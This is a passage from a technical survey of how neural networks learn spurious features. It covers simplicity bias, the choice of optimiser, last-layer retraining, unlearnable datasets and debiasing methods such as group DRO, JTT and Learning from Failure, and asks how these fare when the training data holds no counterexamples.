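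R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ*.

If the XOR weight starts at w₀, it overtakes the spurious weight after a time of

τ* = log(√γ* / w₀) / R.

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With w₀ = 0.01, the formula gives the following values:

| Counterexample share λ | Balance margin γ* | Growth rate R | Crossing time τ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.396 | 13 |
| 0.05 (as in Waterbirds) | 2.94 | 0.280 | 18 |
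| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.014 | 404 |

At a learning rate of 0.05, the first row corresponds to about 250 steps and the last to about 8,100. As λ approaches zero, so does R, and the crossing time goes to infinity.

These numbers are useful for comparing different values of λ, but they don't predict how long a real network would take. The lemma covers one neuron and uses an upper bound on the growth of the XOR weight in place of the actual growth. It also leaves out the time the spurious weight needs to reach the balance point and the effect of the growing XOR weight on the margins. LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that this last omission changes the crossing time by only a bounded amount.

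The lemma doesn't apply at λ = 0, where there is no balance point to start from. The infinite limit also doesn't prove that the true feature could never overtake the spurious one there. The loss never quite reaches zero, and if we set λ = 0 in the same idealised equations and start from a small spurious weight, the XOR weight keeps growing slowly and eventually passes the spurious one. With w₀ = 0.01, this takes tens of millions of time units, far longer than any realistic training run. A real network could be even slower, since the equations use an upper bound for the XOR weight.

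LaBonte and Muthukumar also ran simulations with 100 dimensions and ten neurons. In one run with λ = 0.1, the spurious weights grew quickly and then more slowly, while the XOR weights stayed very small. At larger values of λ, the spurious weights rose and then fell, and several neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps. The neurons then split into two subnetworks, one with large XOR weights and small spurious weights, and the other with small XOR weights and large spurious weights. The XOR subnetwork was larger when there were more counterexamples. The spurious subnetwork remained even when the network had learned to classify both kinds of example correctly.

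The proofs apply to two-layer networks, inputs of +1 and −1, and fresh examples at every step. Real training sets are finite, and a deep network can memorise a few counterexamples without learning the true feature, as may have happened with some of the 240 in Waterbirds. The crossing times may therefore be too short for ordinary training. Under complete correlation there are no counterexamples to memorise, so this difference between theory and practice disappears.

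### The relative complexity of the features

In the XOR model the spurious feature is much simpler than the true one. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, vary the difference between them. Their inputs are also lists of +1s and −1s, with one group of numbers for the true feature and a separate group for the spurious one. In some experiments each feature is a parity, the product of all the numbers in its group. In others it is a staircase function, which depends on the sign of

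x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …

Learning a parity gets exponentially harder as the number of bits in it grows. A staircase function is easier to learn because each term builds on the one before.

Researchers have defined "simple" in different ways, including by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates the classes and by the amount of noise in a feature. If it just meant "whatever the network learned first", simplicity bias would be true by definition. Qiu and colleagues define a feature's complexity by how long gradient-based training takes to learn it. They make the claim testable by measuring this separately for each feature, then examining what happens when both are present.

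Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 100 neurons and measured how long the networks took to learn the true feature. Simpler spurious features caused longer delays, but even one almost as complex as the true feature caused a substantial delay. Stronger correlations also lengthened the delay, but they made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the delay grew suddenly. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a more complex feature has a weaker initial gradient, and that the spurious feature's gradient exceeds the true feature's only once the correlation is strong enough.

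All of these experiments used partial correlations. Even when 99% of the examples were aligned, networks given an unlimited supply of fresh examples eventually learned the true feature perfectly. This result agrees with the finite crossing time at λ = 0.01 but doesn't carry over to λ = 0. Qiu and colleagues note that earlier findings of true features inside ordinarily trained networks hold only if the spurious correlation is imperfect.

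The two features don't always develop one after the other. With staircase functions, the network learned parts of both at the same time. In the XOR model, the network learns the spurious feature first and XOR later, if at all, partly because the spurious feature is very easy and XOR is much harder.

If the true feature is the easier one to learn, the same bias leads the model to rely on it. Swapping the two scales in the linear example makes the flipped margin proportional to −1 + 9, so the model classifies every flipped input correctly.

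### The optimiser and the learning rate

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, also affects which feature the model learns. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, another widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been, so weights with small gradients can still move quickly.

In the linear example, the gradients for the two weights are always in the ratio 3 to 1. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, which makes them equal, so it arrives at weights of (c, c), whereas gradient descent arrives at (3c, c). With Adam's weights, the margin is 4c on training examples and −3c + c = −2c when the spurious feature flips. The model is still wrong on every flipped input, but less confidently. The spurious feature contributes three times as much to the margin as the true one, compared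 with nine times under gradient descent.

Vasudeva and colleagues prove that the choice of optimizer can change which features a two-layer network uses. Their data have one cluster of points for the negative class and two for the positive class, one above the horizontal axis and one below it. Horizontal position alone separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and also uses vertical position. Under gradient descent, every neuron ends up pointing along the horizontal axis, and the boundary is a straight line. Under a simplified form of Adam without momentum, some neurons point diagonally and the boundary bends. The accuracy gain in their simulations was modest, roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

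They also compared the optimisers on datasets with spurious features. In one test the correlation was complete. They put a small coloured patch, two pixels by two, in the corner of images of handwritten digits. Zeros had a red patch, and ones and twos, which together formed the other class, had a green one. They then swapped the colours in the test images. The other tests used partial correlations:

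| Test | Correlation in training | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch | Complete | Accuracy with colours swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digits joined to photographs | 95% aligned | Worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digits joined to photographs | 99% aligned | Worst-group accuracy | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Waterbirds | 95% aligned | Worst-group accuracy | 72.0% | 73.4% |
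| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | Partial | Worst-group accuracy | 43.7% | 69.6% |

(The rows with digits and photographs are for a network called ResNet-18.)

The first row shows that the optimiser can affect how much a network relies on the patch even when there are no counterexamples, and that a network need not rely entirely on a patch that predicts the label perfectly. A network that used only the patch would have scored 0% after the swap, so even with SGD something else determined the answer for about two-thirds of the images. This is a mild test because the patch covers just four pixels and the digits are easy to recognise.

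The second and third rows are less encouraging. Adam was clearly better when 5% of the examples were counterexamples, but when only 1% were, both optimisers did about as badly as possible on the worst group. The 1.5-point difference on Waterbirds is smaller than the spread between Adam's runs. The gap on CivilComments is large, but SGD also had much lower average accuracy (73.0% against 83.7%), so part of the gap probably reflects poorer training in general. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, Vasudeva and colleagues chose the models with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires counterexamples in the validation set.

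Their training curves on the staircase functions of Qiu and colleagues, with 10% counterexamples, suggest how Adam helps when the correlation is partial. Under both optimisers the network learned the spurious feature early. With SGD it largely kept that feature while gradually learning some of the true one, whereas with Adam it quickly lost the spurious feature as it learned the true one. Adam therefore helped the network recover from its early preference but didn't prevent it. In the XOR model, spurious weights shrink only when counterexamples push them down, so it's doubtful that the network could recover this way at λ = 0.

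Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) find in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that larger learning rates make networks rely less on spurious features across many datasets and architectures. In their synthetic and partly synthetic datasets, 2.5% or 10% of the training examples were counterexamples. They propose that at a large learning rate, the network makes confident mistakes on these counterexamples, and the mistakes produce large corrections. This explanation does not apply when the spurious feature predicts the label perfectly, because a network that relies on it makes no such mistakes in training.

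## Is the true feature missing from the network or only unused?

A network that gets every counterexample wrong may still have learned something about the true feature. In most image classifiers, a long stack of layers turns the image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a last linear layer weighs those numbers to produce a score:

f(x) = v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … + vₖhₖ(x).

Suppose such a network relies on the background and ignores the animal. The representation h may lack information about the animal, because the earlier layers never computed it or discarded it. The information may be in h but have small weights in v. Or each number in h may mix the animal with the background, so the last layer can't easily use one without the other. Researchers call this mixing entanglement.

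If only the last-layer weights v are wrong, someone with a small set of counterexamples can refit them in minutes. If the network's features don't contain information about the animal, no choice of v will help and the earlier layers need more training.

True and spurious features can be entangled to different degrees. Let t be the true feature and s the spurious one. If the whole representation is the single number h₁ = t + s, the last layer can't separate them. If the representation also includes h₂ = t + 2s, the last layer can recover t by computing 2h₁ − h₂. But if h₁ and h₂ also contain independent noise of equal variance, the noise in the result has five times that variance (2² + 1²), so a last layer that leaves in some of s may predict better.

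### Retraining the last layer

The standard test is linear probing. Researchers freeze the network, fit a new linear layer to its representations of a balanced dataset, and measure accuracy on held-out balanced data. The balanced data must include examples where the spurious feature predicts the wrong label, because both features predict the label perfectly in the original training images and a probe fitted to those images could rely on either. High accuracy therefore shows that the network encodes the true feature, but not that the training set alone is enough to identify it.

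Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) turned this test into a debiasing method called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network by ERM, discard its last layer and fit a new one by logistic regression to a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. They fit this layer ten times on different balanced subsets and average the weights. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights tends to set the weights of unnecessary features to zero.

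Under partial correlation, this raised worst-group accuracy on the standard Waterbirds data from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% that Kirichenko and colleagues list for group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the training images show blond men, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The balanced images alone couldn't have taught the network about birds, because when they trained every layer from scratch on those images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.6%.

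They also made the correlation complete by deleting the 240 counterexamples from a version of Waterbirds. A network trained on this data had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images. But when they replaced the background of each test image with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, almost as good as the 95.5% of a network trained on birds against grey.

The linear example with weights (3c, c) behaves the same way. It gets every flipped input wrong, but if we set the spurious feature to zero, it gets every input right with margin c. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for a whole image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. So the network was using the bird, but the background often outweighed it.

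### The effect of pretraining

This may not be evidence about the training set, because the network may have encoded birds before training on Waterbirds began. Kirichenko and colleagues followed the usual practice on Waterbirds and started with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs that includes many kinds of bird.

They checked this on the standard datasets, with the counterexamples left in. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

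| Training of the earlier layers | Last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased dataset only, from random weights | Original | 6.9% | 39.8% |
| Biased dataset only, from random weights | Retrained | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | Retrained | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, then the biased dataset | Original | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| ImageNet, then the biased dataset | Retrained | 92.9% | 88.3% |

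On Waterbirds, the ImageNet features reached 88.7% without any training on the biased dataset, and training on it added only about four points. Without ImageNet pretraining, DFR got 53.9%, barely better than guessing between two classes. DFR's success on Waterbirds therefore mostly shows that training on biased data didn't destroy what the network had learned from ImageNet, and the 94% on grey backgrounds may have the same explanation.

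The failure without ImageNet pretraining is also hard to interpret. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute it to the size of the dataset, since a network can't learn much about birds from fewer than 5,000 images, with or without a spurious feature. On CelebA, which is much larger, the network learned more about hair colour from the biased data than from ImageNet, but CelebA contains counterexamples to the spurious correlation.

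For someone who starts from a pretrained model, it makes little difference where the bird features came from. Problems arise when pretraining didn't cover the true feature, such as the signs of a new disease on a radiograph.

### Networks trained from scratch

The more informative experiments use random initial weights and a complete correlation between the spurious feature and the label. Kirichenko and colleagues ran some of these on images with two halves, like the paired digits and photographs in the simplicity bias experiments. The top half always showed a zero or a one, which was the spurious feature. The bottom half determined the label and showed a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version. With no counterexamples in training, a ResNet-20 had a worst-group accuracy of 0% on all three versions.

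Retraining the last layer on balanced images gave high accuracy for the digits and the clothes. To see how much of this accuracy came from training on the true feature, the team trained a control network on only the top halves of the images, so that it never saw a coat or a car. They then fitted a new last layer to its representations of the full images. Accuracy still reached 92.5% for the sevens and nines, 92.1% for the clothes and 61.4% for the vehicles.

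For the clothes and the vehicles, the network trained on complete images did about as well as this control. Filters learned from zeros and ones also help tell a coat from a dress, which is enough to explain the network's success on clothes. It was clearly better than the control only on the sevens and nines, at 99% against 92%. This gap may be partly an artefact, because the control had never processed an image with anything in its lower half. When 1% or 5% of the training images were counterexamples, the retrained layer beat the control on all three versions.

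The 99% figure is still a counterexample to the simple rule that networks learn the true feature only when the correlation is imperfect. But it comes from a case where the two features are nearly equally hard to learn, since both are handwritten digits. Where the features differed most in difficulty, with digits and vehicles, the evidence indicates that training on complete images taught the network nothing useful about vehicles.

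A related test used coloured digits in five classes, with one colour for each class. Here the network was a small convolutional one, again trained from scratch:

| Counterexample share λ | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 0.1 | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.05 | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.005 | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 0 | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained with no correlation between colour and class scored 94.5%. The last column falls gradually, dropping only three points between λ = 0.005 and λ = 0. Training lasted only five passes through the data, so the few counterexamples probably had little time to have an effect. The 77.3% is far above 0%, but digits are simple enough that random filters might account for much of it, and the results include no untrained network for comparison.

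### Suppression of the harder feature

A linear decoder can read features well even from an untrained network, so Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured every feature before and after training. Their images showed ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. In an untrained AlexNet, an early image network, a linear decoder could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. It also read shape and texture well above chance, and shape was easier to read than texture.

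They then trained networks on images in which two of these features both predicted the label perfectly. For the decoders, they used images in which the features were uncorrelated. When shape and colour both predicted the label, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training and shape much less so. In two of AlexNet's layers, shape was less decodable than before training. When the pair was shape and texture, shape was more decodable, and in one layer texture was less decodable than before training. A ResNet-50 also favoured colour over shape and shape over texture.

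Training had thus removed some of the information about a feature that predicted every label. In each case, the trained network favoured the feature that was easier to decode before training, so probing an untrained network, which takes little compute, is a way to guess which feature it will favour once trained.

In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used inputs of 32 zeros and ones. The first half contained an easy feature that a linear rule can extract, and the second half a hard one, an XOR. The hard feature always matched the label in 90% of examples, while they varied how often the easy one matched from 50% to 100%. Once the easy feature matched 80% of labels, a five-layer network already relied on it more than on the hard feature, even though the hard feature predicted the label better. The hard feature also became difficult to decode at that point, and in these networks it was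 decodable only where the network was also using it.

A linear probe could miss a feature that the network encodes nonlinearly, so Hermann and Lampinen also tried decoders with a hidden layer of 64 units, trained on 2,048 examples. These did only slightly better. Yet a decoder could recover the value of a single input about 80% of the time, so the network had kept much of the information needed to compute the XOR without computing it. A powerful enough decoder with enough data might compute the XOR from that information, but its success would be due more to the decoder's computation than to the network's.

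Kirichenko and colleagues accept that such cases exist but argue that in many practical problems the network does learn the true feature well. However, in their strongest practical cases, either the training data contains counterexamples or the network was pretrained on ImageNet, and in most of them both are true. LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose XOR theorem describes a network that learns almost nothing of the true feature, say that DFR's assumption about what networks learn still has no theoretical justification.

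### Entangled features

Even when the network has learned both features, retraining the last layer may not separate them. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, studied this in a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on digits joined to photographs, with ten classes and about 5% counterexamples. They replaced one half of an image at a time with the same half of another image and measured how far the network's output moved. If E_true is the change from swapping the photograph and E_spurious the change from swapping the digit, their measure is the average over images of

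E_true / (E_true + E_spurious).

A value near 100% means the output depends only on the photograph, and a value near 0% means it depends only on the digit.

They applied the same measure inside the network. A convolutional network produces a set of feature maps, each of which records how strongly one filter responds at every position in the image. Most maps as a whole responded to both halves, with values around 50%, but individual positions within a map were usually close to 0% or 100%. The next step, global average pooling, mixed the two halves by replacing each map with its average over all positions. A filter that responds to both the digit at the top and the truck at the bottom then produces a single number that depends on both.

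Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with a weighted one, using an attention module that computes the weights from the image. They trained this module and the last layer on 1,000 balanced images and left the rest of the network frozen.

| Network | Dependence of the output on the true feature |
|---|---|
| Trained without a spurious correlation | 95.6% |
| ERM | 69.9% |
| Last layer retrained (DFR) | 81.6% |
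| Last layer and last convolutional layer retrained | 85.7% |
| Attention module and last layer trained | 95.2% |

The method in the fourth row retrains more weights than the attention module has, so more capacity alone doesn't explain the improvement. Accuracy on counterexamples rose less than the table might suggest, from 67.5% with ERM to 75.6% with DFR and 79.0% with the attention method. The digit can influence a network's scores without changing many of its answers. On coloured digits, where the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels, the attention method did no better than DFR.

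Qiu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their networks, separate groups of neurons handled the true and spurious features, and retraining the last layer helped mainly by reducing the weights on the spurious group. The difference may come from the architecture. In their Boolean data, the two features occupy separate inputs, so a neuron can specialise by ignoring one set, whereas a convolutional filter responds to a matching pattern anywhere in the image. But Qiu and colleagues also report the separation in several image datasets, so the architecture can't fully explain the difference.

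In both studies, the spurious feature was only partially correlated with the label. When the correlation is complete, entanglement may not matter, because attention can only select from existing feature maps. If no filter has learned to respond to trucks, averaging those maps differently won't help.

### Unlearnable datasets

Research on privacy provides a harsher test. Some people want to publish photographs without letting others train on them. One proposal is to add a faint pattern to each image that predicts its class, in the hope that a network will learn only the pattern. Researchers call the result an unlearnable dataset. The published image is x + δ, where x is the original and δ is the pattern, which often changes each pixel by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. When every image has such a pattern, the label is perfectly correlated with a spurious feature that people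 can hardly see.

*Unlearnable Examples* (2021) chooses the pattern to minimise the training error, which leaves a network little error to learn from, much as in gradient starvation. A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 photographs classified 94.77% of clean test images correctly. One trained on photographs perturbed with a different pattern for each image classified only 19.93% correctly, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. *Unlearnable Examples* reports that using one pattern for a whole class was even more effective.

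The clean test images contain no pattern, so nothing in them favors a wrong class. A network that had learned both features but relied more on the pattern should have classified them well, as the Waterbirds network did with grey backgrounds. The collapse in accuracy suggests that useful features are missing, although the last layer might also perform poorly because it was never trained on images without a pattern.

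Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, separated these possibilities with DFR. They saved a ResNet-18 after every pass through a perturbed dataset, fitted a new last layer to 5,000 clean images each time, and reported the best test accuracy for each kind of pattern. Some of their results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training of the earlier layers | Best accuracy with a new last layer |
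|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 35.97% |
| Error-minimising pattern, one per class | 34.09% |
| Error-minimising pattern, one per image | 39.56% |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 66.79% |
| Adversarial pattern, one per image | 69.99% |

Six of the eleven datasets gave a result at least ten points above the untrained network, so calling these datasets "unlearnable" is often wrong. But when each class had a single error-minimising pattern, training left the network slightly worse than one with random weights, so in that case the true features do seem to be missing.

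The adversarial patterns resemble features that networks use to recognise objects, so a network that learns them also learns something useful, which makes the adversarial result less surprising. Random noise has no such content, so the 66.79% result with noise is better evidence that a network can learn about objects when a meaningless feature predicts every label. However, test accuracy peaked in the first few passes through the training data, then fell to chance as the network came to rely on the noise. Choosing the right moment to stop would have required clean images to test on.

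Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argue that networks learned useful features from all eleven datasets, because all of them gave a lower test loss than random weights did. This is weak evidence, because a lower loss may just mean better calibration. With random weights, accuracy was well above chance, but the loss was 2.379, worse than the 2.303 from giving all ten classes equal probability. The new layer on random features must therefore have been badly overconfident.

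They also note that these methods need to perturb a large part of the training set, for instance more than half. A clean image has no pattern, so the network has to use the photograph to predict its label or memorise it. This is true even though the image isn't strictly a counterexample, which would need a pattern that points to the wrong class. The most the defender can hope for is that a network trained on both the clean and perturbed images does no better than one trained on the clean images alone.

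For datasets where every image is perturbed but each class has a single pattern, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed much of the protection without any clean data. They fit a linear classifier to the perturbed images, and it learned the patterns. Then they subtracted from each image its component along the classifier's weights and trained a network on the remainder. The network learned from the photographs, though not as well as from clean ones. The method works because the spurious feature is the easiest one for a linear classifier to learn. If the true feature were easier, the same procedure would remove it.

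## What happens to debiasing methods when there are no counterexamples?

Kirichenko and colleagues could retrain the last layer because they had balanced images to retrain it on. Many debiasing methods have only the biased training set, and they try to correct the model by reweighting the examples in it. When λ = 0, no set of weights can separate the animal rule from the background rule. The methods still run, and they often return a different model than ERM would. Each method uses some test to choose which examples to upweight, and under complete correlation that test has to select examples that aren't counterexamples.

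### Group DRO

Group DRO needs to know which group each training example belongs to. It looks for the model whose worst group does best:

minimise over f: max over g of L_g(f),

where L_g(f) is the average loss in group g. Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced the method, keep a weight q_g for each group and repeat three steps. They multiply q_g by exp(ηL_g), rescale the weights so that they sum to one, and take a gradient step on Σ q_g L_g. A group with a high loss gains weight until the model improves on it.

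A rule that classifies by background gets only 5% of the standard Waterbirds training images wrong, but it misclassifies every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. ERM penalises the rule for its 5% average error, whereas group DRO penalises it for its 100% error in the worst group. A large network can also bring the loss on all four groups to zero by memorising the 240 counterexamples, and Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needs strong regularisation or early stopping to work well.

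Once somebody deletes the 240 images, two groups remain, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. These are simply the two classes, so the group labels add nothing to the class labels. The objective becomes the larger of the two class losses, which is zero for the bird rule and zero for the background rule. (The empty groups have no average loss. If a programmer set their loss to zero, their weights would just shrink relative to the others.)

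Group DRO still differs from ERM in one respect, which is that it gives waterbirds extra weight whenever their loss is higher than that of landbirds. Waterbirds make up 1,057 of the 4,555 remaining images, or 23%. The extra weight corrects for class imbalance and can move the boundary between the classes, but a boundary that separates forests from lakes can balance the classes as well as one that separates the birds.

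### Just Train Twice

Group labels are expensive, because somebody has to know what the spurious feature is and annotate every image for it. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses the mistakes of one network as a substitute. It trains a first network by ERM for a limited time and collects the training examples that this network gets wrong, the error set E. It then trains a second network on

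Σ ℓᵢ (over i not in E) + u Σ ℓᵢ (over i in E),

where u is greater than 1.

If the first network uses only the background, E consists of exactly the 240 counterexamples. With u = 20, they count as much as 4,800 ordinary images, more than the 4,555 aligned ones. The background rule then has a weighted error of 51%, so the second network can greatly lower its loss by learning to recognise birds.

JTT has to stop training its first network at the right time. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained eventually classified all 4,795 images correctly, and E, the set of misclassified images, would then have been empty. JTT can therefore fail to find counterexamples even when the dataset contains them.

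With λ = 0, a first network that uses only the background classifies every training image correctly, so E is empty and the second round of training repeats the first. In practice, a network whose training is stopped early will misclassify some images, but these will all be aligned. Some may have backgrounds that are hard to read, such as a forest with a pond in it. Both features still indicate the correct label on these images, so giving them extra weight favours neither rule, although it might make the network rely more on the bird when the background is unclear.

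Wrong labels are worse, because any extra weight on mislabelled images pushes the second network towards the background. Waterbirds matches each background to the bird's label, so a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird usually appears on water. Classifying this image by its background gives the wrong label it carries, while classifying it by the bird does not. In a dataset without true counterexamples, such images are the only ones on which the two rules differ.

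### Learning from Failure

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks at the same time. They want the first, B, to be as biased as possible. Its loss is

(1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability that B gives to the correct label and q lies between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is p^q times the gradient of the usual one. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual gradient and one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. B therefore concentrates on whatever it already finds easy, which early in training tends to be the aligned examples.

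The second network, D, is the one that people will use. It trains on the usual loss, but the method multiplies each example's loss by a weight,

W = ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D),

where ℓ_B and ℓ_D are the losses of the two networks on that example. The following probabilities are made up to show how the weight behaves:

| Training example | B's probability for the correct label | D's probability for the correct label | Weight W |
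|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, clear background | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Aligned, unclear background | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Counterexample | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

Under partial correlation, the third kind of example gets about 40 times the weight of the first, which makes up for its rarity. When 1% of the training images in a coloured-digit dataset were counterexamples, Nam and colleagues raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0% on images whose colour was unrelated to the digit. The gain disappeared when they trained B with the usual loss, because B then learns something about digits as well as colours, and its mistakes identify the counterexamples less reliably.

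If the training set has no counterexamples, the third row is missing. B can fit every example, and W mostly reflects how clearly each image shows the spurious feature. D can still reach zero weighted loss with either of two rules. The extra weight on images with unclear backgrounds could affect which rule D learns first, but nothing ensures that it will be the right one.

Nam and colleagues assume that counterexamples exist, and say that they do in real applications. The X-ray datasets in which the images for each diagnosis came from a different source are an exception.

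### An apparent success without counterexamples

One of their results seems to contradict this argument. They built a dataset, BAR (biased action recognition), from photographs of six actions, each in a typical place: climbing on a rock wall, diving underwater, fishing at the water's surface, racing on a paved track, throwing on a playing field, and vaulting against the sky. The training set contains only these typical pairs, and the test set contains the same actions in other places. Ordinary training scored 51.9% and Learning from Failure scored 63.0%, a gain of 11 points, apparently without any counterexamples in the training set.

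The correlation in BAR is less clean than in an artificial dataset. Real photographs of a playing field vary, and "place" is a broad category that somebody judged by looking at each picture. Nam and colleagues claim only that most images outside the six pairs are counterexamples. The score for ordinary training also had a spread of about six points over three runs.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, also trained a ResNet-18 on BAR. With ordinary training it scored 63.2%, about the same as Learning from Failure had in the original test. The two papers' results for ordinary training therefore differ by about as much as debiasing gained in the original test, which makes that gain look less impressive.

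They also report results on BFFHQ, a dataset of faces to be classified as young or old. Nearly all the women in its training set are young and nearly all the men are old, but 0.5% of the images are counterexamples. DPR is their own method. DFA, LC and PGD, like Learning from Failure, use a deliberately biased network to find counterexamples. All the figures are accuracies on counterexamples.

| Method | BAR (no counterexamples in training) | BFFHQ (0.5% counterexamples in training) |
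|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.2% | 55.9% |
| JTT | 63.6% | 56.1% |
| LC | 63.5% | 70.6% |
| DFA | 64.7% | 66.0% |
| PGD | 65.4% | 70.1% |
| DPR | 66.1% | 76.8% |

The largest gain is 21 points on BFFHQ and 3 points on BAR, where DPR's score had a spread of 3.3 points. These are different tasks with different numbers of classes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of counterexamples, but it fits the prediction that these methods lose most of their advantage without them.

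Part of DPR's gain on BFFHQ came from randomly rotating the images and changing their colours; without these changes, DPR scored 63.4%. Han and colleagues use them to add variety to the few counterexamples. If the training set has no counterexamples, the changes only add variety to the aligned images.

### Newer ways of finding counterexamples

The derivation of DPR makes the dependence on counterexamples explicit. Han and colleagues start from an objective like that of group DRO but with two groups, the aligned examples and the counterexamples. They assume that the counterexamples have the higher loss, as they would for a biased model, and show that the objective then amounts to drawing example x with probability

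(1/n) · P(counterexample | x) / P(counterexample).

The denominator is λ. With λ = 0, both the numerator and the denominator are zero and the formula is undefined.

The algorithm itself doesn't crash, because it replaces these probabilities with estimates from a biased network. The probability of drawing an example becomes

(1 − pᵢ) / Σⱼ (1 − pⱼ),

where pᵢ is the biased network's probability for the correct label. Dividing by the sum turns small doubts into large differences. Suppose the network gives 0.999 to the correct label on 4,500 of the 4,555 aligned Waterbirds images and 0.9 on the other 55. These 55 images make up 1.2% of the dataset but would receive 55% of the draws, even though the network classifies them correctly and they contain no evidence against the background rule.

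Han and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference in loss between the two groups. The bound includes a term proportional to 1/√n_b, where n_b is the size of the smaller group. When that group is empty, the term is infinite, so the bound places no limit on the difference.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, look at where examples lie in the network's representation instead of at its mistakes. They expect a strong spurious feature to pull counterexamples away from the rest of their class. In their simplified model, the representation of an example is

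(Ba, y, noise),

where y is the label, a is the spurious feature (both +1 or −1) and B is its strength. The centre of a class is then at ((1 − 2λ)By, y, 0), and an example lies closer to the centre of the other class when

1 + (1 − 2λ)B²ay < 0.

For an aligned example, ay = 1 and the left-hand side is always positive. For a counterexample, ay = −1. With λ = 0.05 and B = 2, the left-hand side is then 1 − 3.6 = −2.6, so the counterexample falls among examples of the wrong class and can be identified.

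Li and colleagues then average the centres of the two groups they found within each class, which cancels the spurious part. They learn a transformation that moves every example towards this average, and train a new classifier on the transformed examples. If a class has no examples on the wrong side, they leave it out because they can't estimate an unbiased average for it.

Under complete correlation, no examples lie on the wrong side in this model, however strong the spurious feature is. The same would happen if the spurious feature were too weak to matter. The method therefore can't tell a completely biased dataset from a harmless one. (Their theory assumes that λ is above zero.)

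On standard Waterbirds, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.1% without group labels, compared with 72.6% for ERM. But Li and colleagues learned the transformation from the validation set, where half of the images are counterexamples. The method only had to work without labels for the counterexamples, which is much easier than working without any counterexamples.

Fazla and Hashemi's 2026 method selects a small part of the training set and then trains on it with ERM. They first train a biased network, giving extra weight after each pass to the examples with the lowest loss. They then freeze it and train a second network with the logarithms of the biased network's probabilities added to its scores. On a two-class example, the second network starts with 1% of the largest possible gradient if the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, and with 99% if that probability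 is 0.01.

This deliberately creates gradient starvation on the aligned examples so that the second network learns from the counterexamples. Without counterexamples, the second network receives only a weak signal from the aligned examples, and that signal favours the background as much as the bird.

Fazla and Hashemi cluster the training examples by how badly the biased network fitted them, then select first from the badly fitted cluster. The standard Waterbirds training set has 240 counterexamples, and their 10% limit allows about 480 images, so half of the selection could be counterexamples. ERM on the selected images reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for training on the whole set with balanced classes.

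Their theory supports the split. Early in training, the expected loss is below log 2, the loss of a coin flip, for aligned examples and above it for counterexamples. If every example is aligned, every expected loss is below log 2. A clustering algorithm that looks for two clusters will still return two, but the one with the higher loss will contain aligned images that were harder to learn. The strongest correlation in their main experiments is in a coloured-digit dataset with 0.5% counterexamples.

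Both newer methods therefore still need counterexamples. Like JTT, they remove the need to know which examples these are, but they perform better than JTT on the standard benchmarks.

### Invariant Risk Minimisation

Invariant Risk Minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares environments instead of searching for individual counterexamples. It looks for a representation on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. A common way to train for this is to minimise

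Σ_e [ R_e(f) + μ (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ],

where R_e is the average loss in environment e and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative measures how much the loss in that environment would change if we scaled all the scores up or down a little. It is zero when the model is exactly as confident as the environment justifies.

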